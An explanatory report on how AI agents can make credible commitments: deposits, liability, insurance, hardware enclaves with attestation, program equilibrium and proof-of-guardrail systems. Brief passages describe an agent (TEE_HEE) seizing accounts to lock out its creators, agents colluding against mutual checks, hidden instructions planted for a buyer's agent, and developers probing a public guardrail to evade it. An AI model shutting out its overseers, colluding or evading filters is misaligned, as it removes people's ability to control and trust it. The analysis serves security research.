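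Suppose the dataset contains medical records, and a leak would cost the patients 10,000. Encrypting the files costs the provider 10 and lowers the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1%. This is worthwhile because it lowers the expected harm from 100 to 10. Without encryption, the job shouldn't happen, because the expected harm exceeds the 90 that the client and the provider gain together. But encryption reduces the expected loss of a provider with only 200 to lose by just 1.80, so the provider skips it and takes the job anyway, even if it is certain to be held liable for a leak.

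With about 1,100 at stake, the provider would encrypt the files, so the deposit can be much smaller than the harm. Shavell found that a smaller amount may be enough if the penalty applies only to careless parties, because careful parties then avoid it entirely. If encryption only halved the risk, the provider would need 2,000 at stake under a contract that penalised every leak, but 1,000 under one that penalised only leaks of unencrypted files. The second contract requires a way to check whether the provider encrypted them.

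For some harms, no realistic deposit is large enough. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

Software agents can easily become judgment-proof. An owner can withdraw an agent's profits every day and leave its wallet nearly empty. An owner with 20,000 can also split it among a hundred copies of an agent, each holding 200, and a victim who can't link the copies can claim only from the one that did the damage. An agent can also abandon its identity and start again under a new one.

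*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes defendants who disappear from defendants who can't pay, two problems that earlier researchers often treated as one. A deposit deals with disappearance because the contract already holds the money. It doesn't help if the agent never had enough money, or if the harm is discovered after the contract has returned the deposit.

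Large compulsory deposits also keep out agents that ought to take part. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) presents a model in which the best minimum is always below the full harm, because a higher one excludes participants with few assets whose work is worth more than its expected harm. Requiring a deposit of 10,000 for the medical records would exclude many small providers, including careful ones whose expected harm is only 10. Shavell adds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm can harm only its own customers, who can consider the risk before they buy. That reasoning applies to the client, who can decide how large a deposit to ask for, but not to the patients, who have no say.

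### One deposit behind many promises

Suppose an agent with 1,000 makes promises to five clients and shows each of them the same deposit. Breaking any one promise would gain the agent 400, so each client sees a deposit more than twice that gain. But if the agent breaks all five promises, it gains 2,000 and loses 1,000.

Since locking up money is expensive, agents have an incentive to count the same deposit toward more than one promise. A contract can prevent this by reserving a separate part of the deposit for each promise. If each promise needs slightly more than 400, a deposit of 1,000 covers only two.

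Ethereum validators already reuse their deposits, in a practice called *restaking*. They take the ether they have locked up as collateral and pledge it to other services too, such as data storage. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) shows that this is safe only if every group of validators has combined deposits worth at least as much as the group could gain by corrupting every service it can. In one unsafe example, three validators with deposits of 1 each can corrupt four services and gain 4, which leaves them 1 better off after losing their deposits.

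A network that only just meets this condition is fragile, because a software error could suddenly destroy some of the deposits. Others may then find an attack profitable, lose their own deposits as a penalty, and leave further services exposed. Suppose deposits exceed the possible gains by at least a fraction γ, and an accident destroys a fraction ψ of all deposits. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that the total loss, including all the attacks that follow, is at most

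(1 + 1/γ) · ψ.

With a margin of 10%, an accident that destroys 0.1% of the deposits can lead to a total loss of at most 1.1%. With a margin of 1%, the limit is 10.1%. Durvasula and Roughgarden show that some networks come arbitrarily close to these worst-case limits.

A service can also become unsafe when an agent that doesn't run it loses its deposit. Suppose agents A, B and C each have a deposit of 1, and each pair runs one service. Corrupting a service gains 1 and requires all the agents still running it. If all three agents corrupted every service, they would gain 3 and lose 3 in deposits. But if C loses its deposit and drops out, A and B can corrupt all three services, gaining 3 and losing only 2. The service run by A and B is now unsafe, even though C never helped run it.

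*How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) notes that the margin a service needs can depend on any number of other services. Durvasula and Roughgarden also give a rule that a group of services can apply without knowing about the rest of the network. The group must assume that anyone who has also pledged a deposit elsewhere might join an attack, even if they would not profit from it. A client dealing with a single agent can use a simpler rule and count only the money that nobody else can claim.

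### The deposits behind the blockchain

An agent's deposit is only as safe as the blockchain that records it, and many blockchains themselves rely on deposits for security. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2023) argues that this kind of security is prohibitively expensive. Protecting a blockchain is a recurring cost, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the cost must be large relative to the one-off gain from an attack and rises in proportion to that gain. The version published in 2025 covers locked deposits as well as computing work.

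For example, suppose an attacker could gain $1 billion and only the threat of losing deposits prevents the attack. The validators have to keep more than $1 billion locked up. If locking up money costs 5% a year, this costs them over $50 million annually, and the cost doubles if the amount to be protected doubles. A court doesn't have to set aside money for every contract it might enforce. In a 2024 version, Budish limits the conclusion to blockchains that get no implicit support from the rule of law.

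*Pravuil* (2021) summarises a follow-up study, which found that deposits cost as much as mining, though the cost is tied-up capital instead of electricity and chips. It also found that a blockchain run by approved operators could be cheaper if something outside the system sets their reward. Knowing who the operators are can therefore replace some of the capital.

Deposits also deter attackers only if the system can confiscate them in time. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) describes a design in which honest validators obtain proof of guilt and agree on the penalty before the attackers can sell their stake. The design works if honest validators are always active, messages arrive within a known time, and the attackers control less than two thirds of the deposits. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no design can guarantee that attackers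 with a third of the deposits will pay for an attack. Budish and colleagues see this as justifying Ethereum's long waiting period for withdrawals. An agent's deposit also needs a long waiting period, so that the system can confiscate it before the agent withdraws it.

### An owner who pays

An agent that can't afford a deposit may have an owner who can. The law often makes one party pay for harm caused by another, as employers do for employees. According to Shavell, this reduces risk if the party that pays has enough to lose and can control the other's behavior. If the owner of the hundred copies is liable for all of them, dividing 20,000 among their wallets no longer protects the money.

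Like an ordinary lawsuit, this remedy requires an owner whom the victim can identify and sue. The owner must also be able to monitor the agent. In the 2005 paper, Shavell notes that if the liable party can't observe how careful the other party is, liability doesn't directly make the other party more careful. Owners may also respond by moving their assets out of reach, for example into a separate company.

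Others may share responsibility with the owner. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent may rely on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, any of which third parties may control. Gong adds that a traditional financial market has to settle who is liable before it lets an agent trade, while a software-controlled account can start trading on a blockchain without this step. An owner's liability is therefore least useful where agents can most easily trade anonymously.

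### Underwriters

An underwriter agrees to cover a loss in return for a premium. Builders, for example, buy performance bonds, which pay the customer if the builder doesn't finish the job.

Insurance can let in participants that a deposit requirement would exclude. In an example from Shavell, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. Most people gain 5 from it and should stay out, while the others gain 15 and should take part. A required deposit of 50 discourages the people who gain 5, because they would lose 5 of the deposit on average, as much as they gain. But it also excludes people who gain 15 and own less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full harm costs 10, so people who gain 5 still stay out, but anyone who gains 15 can take part with 10 in assets.

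Whether insurance makes people more careful depends on monitoring. If the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium, Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best deposit requirement. If it can't, insurance may be worse than a deposit, because insured people have less reason to be careful. Even paying the premium can make people less careful, since somebody with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for insurance has only $170,000 left to lose.

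Hua and colleagues reduce this problem by having the client buy insurance and the agent post collateral. If the job fails, the agent loses its collateral before the insurance pays out. In their currency-exchange example, the client pays a $0.20 premium to insure the $10, and the agent posts $1.

In the paper's model, a client entrusts a sum *M* to an agent, and the underwriter estimates the probability of failure as *q*. The underwriter requires collateral equal to a share *c* of *M*, where

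*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*q* − *m*))).

The share is one half when *q* equals *m*, and *s* determines how sharply it rises with *q*. If the underwriter adds a markup λ to its expected loss, the premium is

*q* · (1 − *c*) · *M* · (1 + λ).

Suppose the client entrusts 1,000 to an agent with an estimated failure rate of 15%, *m* is 20% and *s* is 10. The agent has to post 378. The underwriter's expected loss on the remaining 622 is 93, so a 20% markup makes the premium 112. An agent with only 200 still couldn't take the job.

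Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Clients estimated the risk from 100 past results, with some random error, and bought insurance if their expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90% of the time if the amount was negligible, but only 10% of the time if it equalled the whole sum. If a provider refused, the client went ahead uninsured half the time and otherwise cancelled.

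With perfect risk estimates and no markup, 44.6% of transactions used underwriting and clients' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up 1,412 in debt. With a markup of 100%, 12.6% of transactions used underwriting and losses fell by 24%. The underwriter made a profit at every tested markup of 10% or more. When it wrongly treated every job as riskless, the share of transactions using underwriting rose to 82% and the underwriter lost 67,483.

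These results probably exaggerate the benefit to clients. The figures for clients' losses leave out the premiums they paid, and a bankrupt underwriter in the simulation still pays every claim. The simulation also doesn't test whether collateral makes providers more careful, because each provider's failure rate is fixed. In the markup tests, failures fell by 12% to 23% only because clients cancelled some of the riskier jobs.

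Hua and colleagues say they didn't calibrate the simulation to real markets, and regard estimating risk as the main obstacle. Three of the seven researchers work for t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, or for Virtuals, which has its own protocol for commerce between agents.

An underwriter also needs to know which agent it is insuring. A record of past jobs is of little use if the agent can sell its identity or its owner can replace the model overnight. If thousands of insured agents use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

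### Pools and future income

Agents can also pool their deposits. If ten providers each contribute 200, the pool can pay a victim up to 2,000. This improves compensation but doesn't necessarily deter cheating. Suppose a provider with a 10% chance of getting caught needs 500 at stake to be deterred. If it cheats and 500 is taken from the pool, it loses only 50 when the providers split the loss equally, and only 200 when its own contribution is used first.

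The other members have a reason to check each other's work and expel careless members, since they pay for the rest of the loss. But this works only if they can observe that work and are separate from each other. If one owner controls eight of the ten members, those eight won't report each other. Pools are also vulnerable to shared flaws, since a fault in all ten members may cause far more than 2,000 in damage.

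An agent with little money can instead put its future income at risk. If a provider expects to earn 40 on each of ten more jobs, and clients will stop hiring it if they catch it cheating, it has up to 400 to lose. It needs 500 at stake when the chance of getting caught is 10%, so a deposit of 100 covers the rest. The deposit has to grow as the number of remaining jobs falls.

Future income deters cheating only if getting caught would end that income. Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued that a powerful attacker would do better to keep earning new coins than to undermine their value. But according to Budish and colleagues, there is only weak evidence that such attacks make the price crash.

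A marketplace can turn future income into a deposit by holding back part of each payment. If it keeps 20 from every job, the provider will have a deposit of 500 after 25 jobs. Until then, a provider that owns 200 can take smaller jobs. If the price is 40 and the work costs 24, a deposit of 200 is enough even with a 10% chance of getting caught. Firms may also be able to borrow against future profits to pay for insurance, as Shavell notes, but the lender has to know who will repay the loan.

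A provider that changes its name can still lose money the marketplace has withheld. Its future income is at risk only if clients can recognise it later and it would earn less under a new identity.

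## How does a chip prove which program it is running?

A deposit makes cheating expensive, but a provider can still cheat and lose the deposit. With an enclave, the provider can instead give the dataset job to a program that the provider can't alter. The client needs the hardware to protect that program from the provider, and needs evidence that it is the right program.

### What an enclave shields, and from whom

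A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The software that divides the server among them, the *hypervisor*, can normally read and change everything in their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD designed its SEV-SNP technology on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. It also detects attempts to change the memory, rearrange it or restore old contents. The provider therefore can't read the client's records while the program is processing them, or edit the running program so that it skips the cleaning.

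This protection stops at the edge of the chip, so the program has to encrypt anything it sends over a network or saves to a disk. The provider can still switch the machine off and may learn something from the timing of the program's operations. Running a program in an enclave doesn't make its bugs any harder to exploit. The client also has to trust AMD, and trust whoever has the machine not to physically tamper with it while it is running.

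### Attestation step by step

The details vary between manufacturers, but a typical exchange goes like this.

1. The provider starts the program, and the hardware computes the measurement, a hash of what it loads.
2. The client sends a random number that it has never used before, called a *nonce*.
3. The program creates a key pair inside the enclave and keeps the private key there. It puts the nonce and a hash of the public key in a part of the report reserved for its own data.
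4. The hardware adds the measurement and the version of its firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. It then signs the report with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer put in the chip.
5. The client follows a chain of certificates from that signature to the manufacturer. It checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the keys and that the firmware is up to date.
6. The client compares the measurement with one that it computed from the published source code, and checks the nonce and the public key.

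If everything matches, the client encrypts the dataset so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read it. Skipping any of the checks would let the provider cheat.

| Missing check | What the provider could do |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Load a program that takes the 100 and returns junk |
| Nonce | Show a saved report from an honest program that it has since replaced |
| Public key | Forward a report from an honest program on another machine while the client deals with a dishonest one |
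| Certificates | Invent a report and sign it with its own key |
| Revoked keys and firmware | Forge a report using a stolen key or a known flaw |

The public key, like a nonce, gives some protection against the reuse of old reports, because an old report is of little use once the enclave and its private key are gone. But without a nonce, the client can't tell whether that enclave is still running or whether somebody has since extracted its key.

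Forwarding is also a risk when a program relies on separate software on the same machine to fetch the report. In the *PRA-TLS* (2026) design, protected programs on the same machine derive the same secret key from the hardware, and one of them encrypts the nonce with it. If an attacker forwards the request to another machine, the program there derives a different key and cannot decrypt the nonce.

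In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested several of these failures on a software imitation of a security chip. The checks accepted a correct, fresh report. They rejected an old report presented with a new nonce, a report with a value altered to simulate a swapped AI model, and a genuine report attached to a forged record of what an agent had done. The test shows that the protocol works as designed, but because it didn't use a real chip, it provides no evidence that real hardware is secure.

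### Why the build must be reproducible

The client can read the program's source code, but the hardware hashes the compiled program. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date. One different byte changes the hash, and the client can't tell from the hash whether the difference is a harmless date or a hidden back door.

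A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Reproducing a build requires the complete set of build tools, an environment that behaves the same way every time, and about as much computing power as the original build, according to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026). The provider could publish the compiled program instead. The client could then compute the hash easily, but would have to work out what the program does from machine instructions.

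With an *attestable build*, the client doesn't have to compile anything. The provider compiles the program inside an enclave, and the hardware signs a record of which source went in and which program came out. *Kettle* (2026) describes such a system and notes that in exchange, the client has to trust the hardware for the build as well. Kettle itself is built reproducibly, since otherwise clients would have the same doubts about the build tool.

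A match covers only what the hardware measured at startup. A virtual machine may later load other files, including a language model's parameters. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how an attested server can hash these files as it loads them and add the hashes to its report. Without this step, the client knows which server software is running but not which model.

### The main families

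| System | What it protects | What it measures | What signs the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program, or part of one | The program as loaded | An Intel enclave on the same machine |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Its initial memory | An Intel enclave on the same machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its initial memory | A small security processor on the chip |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented server | The image file it starts from | Amazon's hypervisor |
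| Nvidia confidential computing | A graphics processor (GPU) | Its firmware and driver | A security processor on the GPU |

SGX gives the client the least code to check. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the client has to trust an entire operating system as well as the program. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX for complex software, because programs run on it much as they do on an ordinary server.

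Nitro Enclaves depend on the hypervisor, which the Intel and AMD systems assume is hostile. If the provider rents its server from Amazon, a Nitro enclave can keep the provider out, but both agents have to trust Amazon.

Large language models usually run on GPUs. To protect a GPU, Nvidia's system also needs a protected virtual machine on the main processor, such as one using TDX or AMD's SEV, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys and encrypt the data they exchange, because the host could tamper with the connection between them. The GPU signs its report with a key derived from secrets embedded in the chip, and a chain of five certificates links that key to Nvidia. The verifier then compares the GPU's firmware and driver with Nvidia's reference values.

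The GPU's report therefore doesn't identify the AI model, so the client has to learn which model is running from the virtual machine's report. The client also needs to know that the two reports belong together, or the provider could combine a genuine report from its own processor with one from somebody else's GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) solves this by putting the GPU's report in the part of the TDX report reserved for the program's data, so that one signature covers both. Nvidia keeps much of its system secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of it from patents and observations of its behaviour.

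### How a smart contract can check an attestation

*Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) points out that an Intel attestation report isn't addressed to a particular reader. Anyone with Intel's public root key can check it, including a smart contract. The contract can use the hash of a recent block as the nonce, because nobody could have known that hash much earlier. The contract can't look up the manufacturer's list of revoked keys, so somebody has to post that list on the blockchain.

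Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and a simple payment uses 21,000. Checking a full report used about 12.55 million gas, as much as about 600 simple payments, in a test described in *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025). The contract can check one report and store the enclave's public key, then use that key to check the signature on each message. Each signature check takes about 40,000 gas, by the estimate in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025). For 100 messages, the total would fall from 1,255 million gas to about 17 million. The stored key should expire after a while, in case the manufacturer later finds a flaw in the firmware.

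For the dataset job, the agents could agree on a program that tests whether the data is clean and run it in an enclave. The escrow would pay the provider 100 only after receiving a "pass" signed with that enclave's key. The program would then be the contract's oracle, and neither agent could change its result without breaking into the enclave.

In *TeeMAF*, Liu, Lee and Qiao (2026) propose a design in which the contract doesn't check any reports. The application's owner creates a key pair, registers the public key with the contract and gives the private key to a separate service. The service passes the private key only to an enclave with the right measurement. This protects an honest owner from whoever hosts the program, but because the owner has had the private key, they could use it to sign messages from any other program. A client in the dataset trade should therefore insist on a key that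 the enclave created itself.

### What it costs to run a language model in an enclave

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors. SGX and TDX reduced *throughput*, the amount of text generated per second, by less than 10% and increased the delay for each word by up to 20%. When a model was spread across two processors, the overhead of TDX rose to between 12% and 24%, partly because the processors had to encrypt everything they sent each other. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, throughput fell by 4% to 8%.

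Three researchers at Mozilla measured a larger loss on the same type of GPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first piece of text. Throughput fell by about 15% for the smaller of two models and 17% for the larger one. (The paper gives higher figures because it divides the loss by the reduced speed rather than the normal one.)

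Software settings may explain much of the difference between such results. On Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports performance losses of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. The GPU itself calculated as fast as before, and the delays came from communication. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and standard software often left the GPU idle while it waited for data. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs had to encrypt the traffic between them. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

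If the provider's entire cost of 60 were rented GPU time, a 3% loss of throughput would raise it to about 62, and a 15% loss to about 71. A 40% loss would raise it to 100, leaving no profit at the agreed price. The loss tends to shrink when the GPU handles more text at once, as *EnclaveX* (2026) reports for Nvidia's H200. An agent that processes large batches should therefore lose less throughput than one that answers short, occasional questions.

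### Attesting code that must stay private

The provider's cleaning method may be a trade secret. If the provider publishes neither the source nor the compiled program, the client can't compute the measurement. The client could accept a hash from the provider, but would then know only that a program with that hash is running.

Imamura's solution is to have two public programs handle the secret code inside enclaves.

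1. A *builder* compiles the source. Its attestation links the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program.
2. An *auditor* tests the same source, for example to see whether the program could send the client's data to anyone else. Its attestation links the hash of the source to the test results.
3. The provider runs the finished program in an enclave and attests it to the client in the usual way.
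4. The client checks that the running program has the measurement in the builder's attestation, and that the builder and the auditor used the same source and build settings.

The client can then conclude that the running program came from source code that passed the tests, without seeing the program or the source code. It can rely on the builder and the auditor because both are public, which lets it compute their measurements itself.

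An auditor can also test a secret AI model and attest its score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes doing this by running AI safety benchmarks in enclaves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a funding agency that keeps its scoring rules secret. An auditor could confirm that the agency had used the declared model and rules on an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

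A provider could run a hundred audits with different settings and show the client only the one its code passed, so Imamura recommends that clients specify the tests they require. The client also has to trust the compiler and the testing tools inside the two public programs, and an audit of the source may miss a library that the program loads only when it runs. If the manufacturer revokes the firmware on which the builder or auditor ran, the provider has to repeat the build or audit. Unless the build is reproducible, repeating it may produce a program with a different measurement, which the provider would have to install in place of the old one.

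Imamura has built only a prototype of the auditor, which runs a standard security scanner on a Python script inside an SGX enclave and attests the result.

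## What can an agent promise by proving which code it runs?

Two agents that can read each other's code can cooperate even if neither would otherwise trust the other, as long as the code they read is the code that runs. Game theorists worked out how to do this long before enclaves existed. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program equilibrium* (2011), credit the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. The standard version comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

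### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Suppose the client and provider have to act simultaneously in the dataset trade. Without such programs, both cheat and get nothing. Now suppose the client submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat."

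| Provider submits | Client's program | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Pays | 40 |
| A program that always cheats | Keeps the money | 0 |
| A program that always delivers | Keeps the money | −60 |

The provider's best choice is to submit the same program. The client can reason the same way about the provider, so both cooperate, even though they deal with each other only once.

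Tennenholtz also proves that programs like this can support any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if everyone else tried to minimize its payoff. In the dataset trade that amount is zero, because either side can refuse to take part. The programs could therefore support a deal in which the client always pays and the provider delivers only 70% of the time, so that the client gains 5 on average and the provider 58. Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium, so although reading each other's code makes a fair deal possible, the players still have to settle on it.

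### Why exact matching is fragile

If the provider adds a comment to its program, the program behaves as before, but its text no longer matches the client's. The client's program then cheats, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. If two companies wrote their agents separately, the texts would never match.

Later designs look at what the other program does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats if it finds none. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if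 it can prove that the other will. The reason is related to Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, it can prove the claim. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so the proof exists and both programs find it.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead. Its program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that has a 5% chance of stopping at each step. The last step is always to cooperate, and every earlier step copies it. A provider whose program always cheats would get the client's 100 only 5% of the time, for an average of 5 instead of 40. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*) note that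 simulation-based programs treat two opponents alike if they act the same way.

Neither method is easy to apply to large neural networks, which are too opaque for such proofs and often too secret for others to simulate. Partial information can still help. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. The researchers see this as a risk because some AI safety methods rely on agents checking each other's work, and agents that cooperated in that setting would be colluding.

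In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer guarantees that it runs the programs the players read. A provider with its own machine could show the client one program and run another. Attestation lets the client check which program is running. Two agents could also use the exact-match rule by comparing measurements, but it is simpler for them to agree on one program, run it in one enclave and give it their separate instructions.

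### Pay for the idea or delete it

An inventor usually has to show an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay for it. The usual remedy is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which lets the inventor sue if the buyer uses the idea without permission. But the inventor has to discover the theft and prove it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents inspect the idea inside an enclave, which deletes the idea if there is no deal.

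Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment but only 20 if the inventor develops it alone. An inventor who shows it without protection may end up with nothing, so the inventor keeps it secret and a possible gain of 80 is lost. With an enclave, the sale works as follows.

1. The inventor gives the invention to its agent, and the buyer gives its own agent a budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent inside the enclave.
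3. The buyer's agent offers a price or leaves. The inventor's agent accepts the price or leaves.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes everything from the session.

The model assumes that the agents split the gain from trade equally. If the invention is worth ω with the buyer and αω without, the price is θω, where

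θ = (1 + α)/2.

Here α is 0.2, so θ is 0.6 and the price is 60. Each side ends up 40 better off than without a deal. Stephenson and colleagues prove that with perfect agents and a secure enclave, there is only one equilibrium, in which the inventor reveals everything and the buyer pays this price.

The same design solves a problem that deposits couldn't in the dataset trade, where the client kept the dataset whatever it reported. In the enclave, a client that refuses to pay loses the dataset. It gains 50 by accepting good data and would lose 100 by accepting junk, so it has a reason to give its agent honest instructions, and nobody needs a deposit. But the program should fix the price of 100 before the work starts. If the agents bargained over a finished dataset that nobody else wanted, an equal split of its value of 150 would give the provider 75, only 15 more than its costs.

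Because real enclaves can fail, Stephenson and colleagues also calculate how valuable a secret they can protect. They split it among enclaves run by different companies, so that *k* companies would have to collude to read it. If the colluders have a probability *p* of getting caught, and each then loses *C*, collusion doesn't pay as long as

(1 − *p*) · ω/*k* ≤ *p* · *C*.

For a secret that any three of five companies could reconstruct, they estimate *p* at 4.4% and *C* at $7.5 billion, which gives a limit of about $1 billion. Both numbers are rough guesses. The $7.5 billion assumes that a discovered breach would wipe out all of a company's future income from enclaves, and the 4.4% assumes that joint breaches are much easier to detect than separate ones. If they weren't, *p* would be 1.5% and the limit about $340 million. An inventor with an idea worth more than the limit would reveal only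 part of it, which works only if that part is useful without the rest.

### When the agents make mistakes

To see how mistakes affect the deal, suppose the invention is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and the inventor's share is still 60%. The buyer's agent adds a random error to each price it offers, and the inventor's agent rejects any price that is too low. The buyer's agent has a budget of 60, the correct price for an invention worth 100.

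The buyer loses money on average once errors can exceed 40 in either direction without the budget cap, or 60 with it. These are very large errors, since the correct price averages only 30. The buyer's tolerance for error also depends on how the two sides split the gain. If errors can be twice as large as the budget, the buyer comes out ahead only if the inventor's share is below 6/11, or about 55%.

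Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement preserves most of the gains from trade. But in their model, even tiny errors make half of all deals fail, because the inventor's agent rejects a price that is only slightly too low. The buyer's average gain falls from 20 to 10 or less.

If the errors are small, the buyer's agent can avoid most of this loss by offering a little extra. With errors of at most 5, adding 5 to every offer would save all the deals and raise the buyer's average gain from about 9 to about 15. Stephenson and colleagues consider this remedy only for errors of up to twice the budget, where they find that a small extra payment helps only if the inventor's share is below one half. That never happens when the agents split the gain equally.

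A buyer can also withstand random errors more easily than deliberate deception. The inventor supplies the material that the buyer's agent reads, and could exaggerate the invention's results or hide instructions in it. The cap limits the loss to 60 per deal, but a successful trick could cost the buyer 60 in every deal.

A buyer can also set a low cap to bargain for a lower price. If the buyer's agent can't spend more than 30, an inventor who would earn only 20 alone may accept 30 instead of 60. But the buyer would lose inventions whose owners could earn more than 30 alone, and the inventor could respond to the cap by revealing less.

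### Keys that only a program can use

An agent's owner normally holds its wallet key and can empty the wallet at any time. If the agent's program creates the key inside an enclave and never releases it, only the program can sign payments. A stranger can then use the attestation to check which rules govern the money. If those rules don't let the owner withdraw the agent's profits, the money stays available to pay for any harm the agent causes.

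Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent that had sole control of an Ethereum wallet and an account on the social network X. The program could create the wallet key itself, but the agent's creators already knew the password to the X account. The program therefore took over an email account, checked that it had no recovery options, and changed its password. It then changed the X password, linked the X account to that email address, removed phone numbers and connected apps, and ended all other sessions. Finally, it requested an attestation containing the account's name, which showed outsiders that the creators had locked themselves out.

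The program was set to release the passwords to the creators after seven days, and the creators could switch the machine off at any time. They also had to trust OpenRouter, an outside service, to run the language model faithfully. The company X could presumably have taken the account back too.

Sole control of a wallet doesn't make a language model trustworthy, because someone could talk the model into paying them. Fixed rules on the wallet's key are easier to check. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet that attaches such rules to a key nobody ever sees, a technique called *key encumbrance*. The rules set who can use the key, for what and until when. For example, a wallet with 15 ether could let Alice spend 5 and Bob spend 10 during the same week. The wallet's manager can't withdraw a permission early, so granting one works as a promise.

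A user could cheat by collecting signatures in advance. For example, Alice could have the wallet sign a transfer of her 5 ether to another account, sell her right to that ether to Carol, and then submit the transfer. To prevent this, the wallet won't pass control of an asset to someone else while an unused signature could still spend it.

People can also use key encumbrance to get around other people's rules. Many blockchain systems assume that only one person controls each account. If a company gives somebody tokens that they can't sell for a year, the recipient can secretly sell control of the account instead. Voters can sell their votes the same way. Secret sales could also weaken deposits. An agent might show a client 500 in locked tokens after selling the right to get them back, so the buyer would bear the loss if the agent cheated. Buyers would probably pay less because of this risk,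 but the client wouldn't know about the sale.

Austgen and colleagues recommend a countermeasure called *complete knowledge*, a proof that someone knows the key directly and can use it without restrictions. An agent whose key never leaves its enclave couldn't provide this proof, so a service that required it would also exclude agents with honest reasons for restricting their keys.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

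A *guardrail* is a filter that checks an agent's answers or actions and blocks unsafe ones. A developer may advertise a guardrail without running it, and users can't check because the agent's design is usually secret. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put the guardrail in a public program that runs in an enclave. The hardware measures this program before the developer loads the private agent into it, and all the agent's messages then pass through the program. For each answer, the program gets an attestation containing a hash of the user's message and the answer, so the user can check that this answer went through the guardrail.

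The researchers tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. They changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification detected every change. Hashes and signatures should detect such changes, so the test mainly shows that the system works as designed. Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but still only 19 cents an hour.

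The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it ran. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. At that rate, 46 of every 100 unsafe answers from an agent would get through, each with a valid attestation.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can privately test ways to get past it until one works. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that provides a valid proof along with false advice. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

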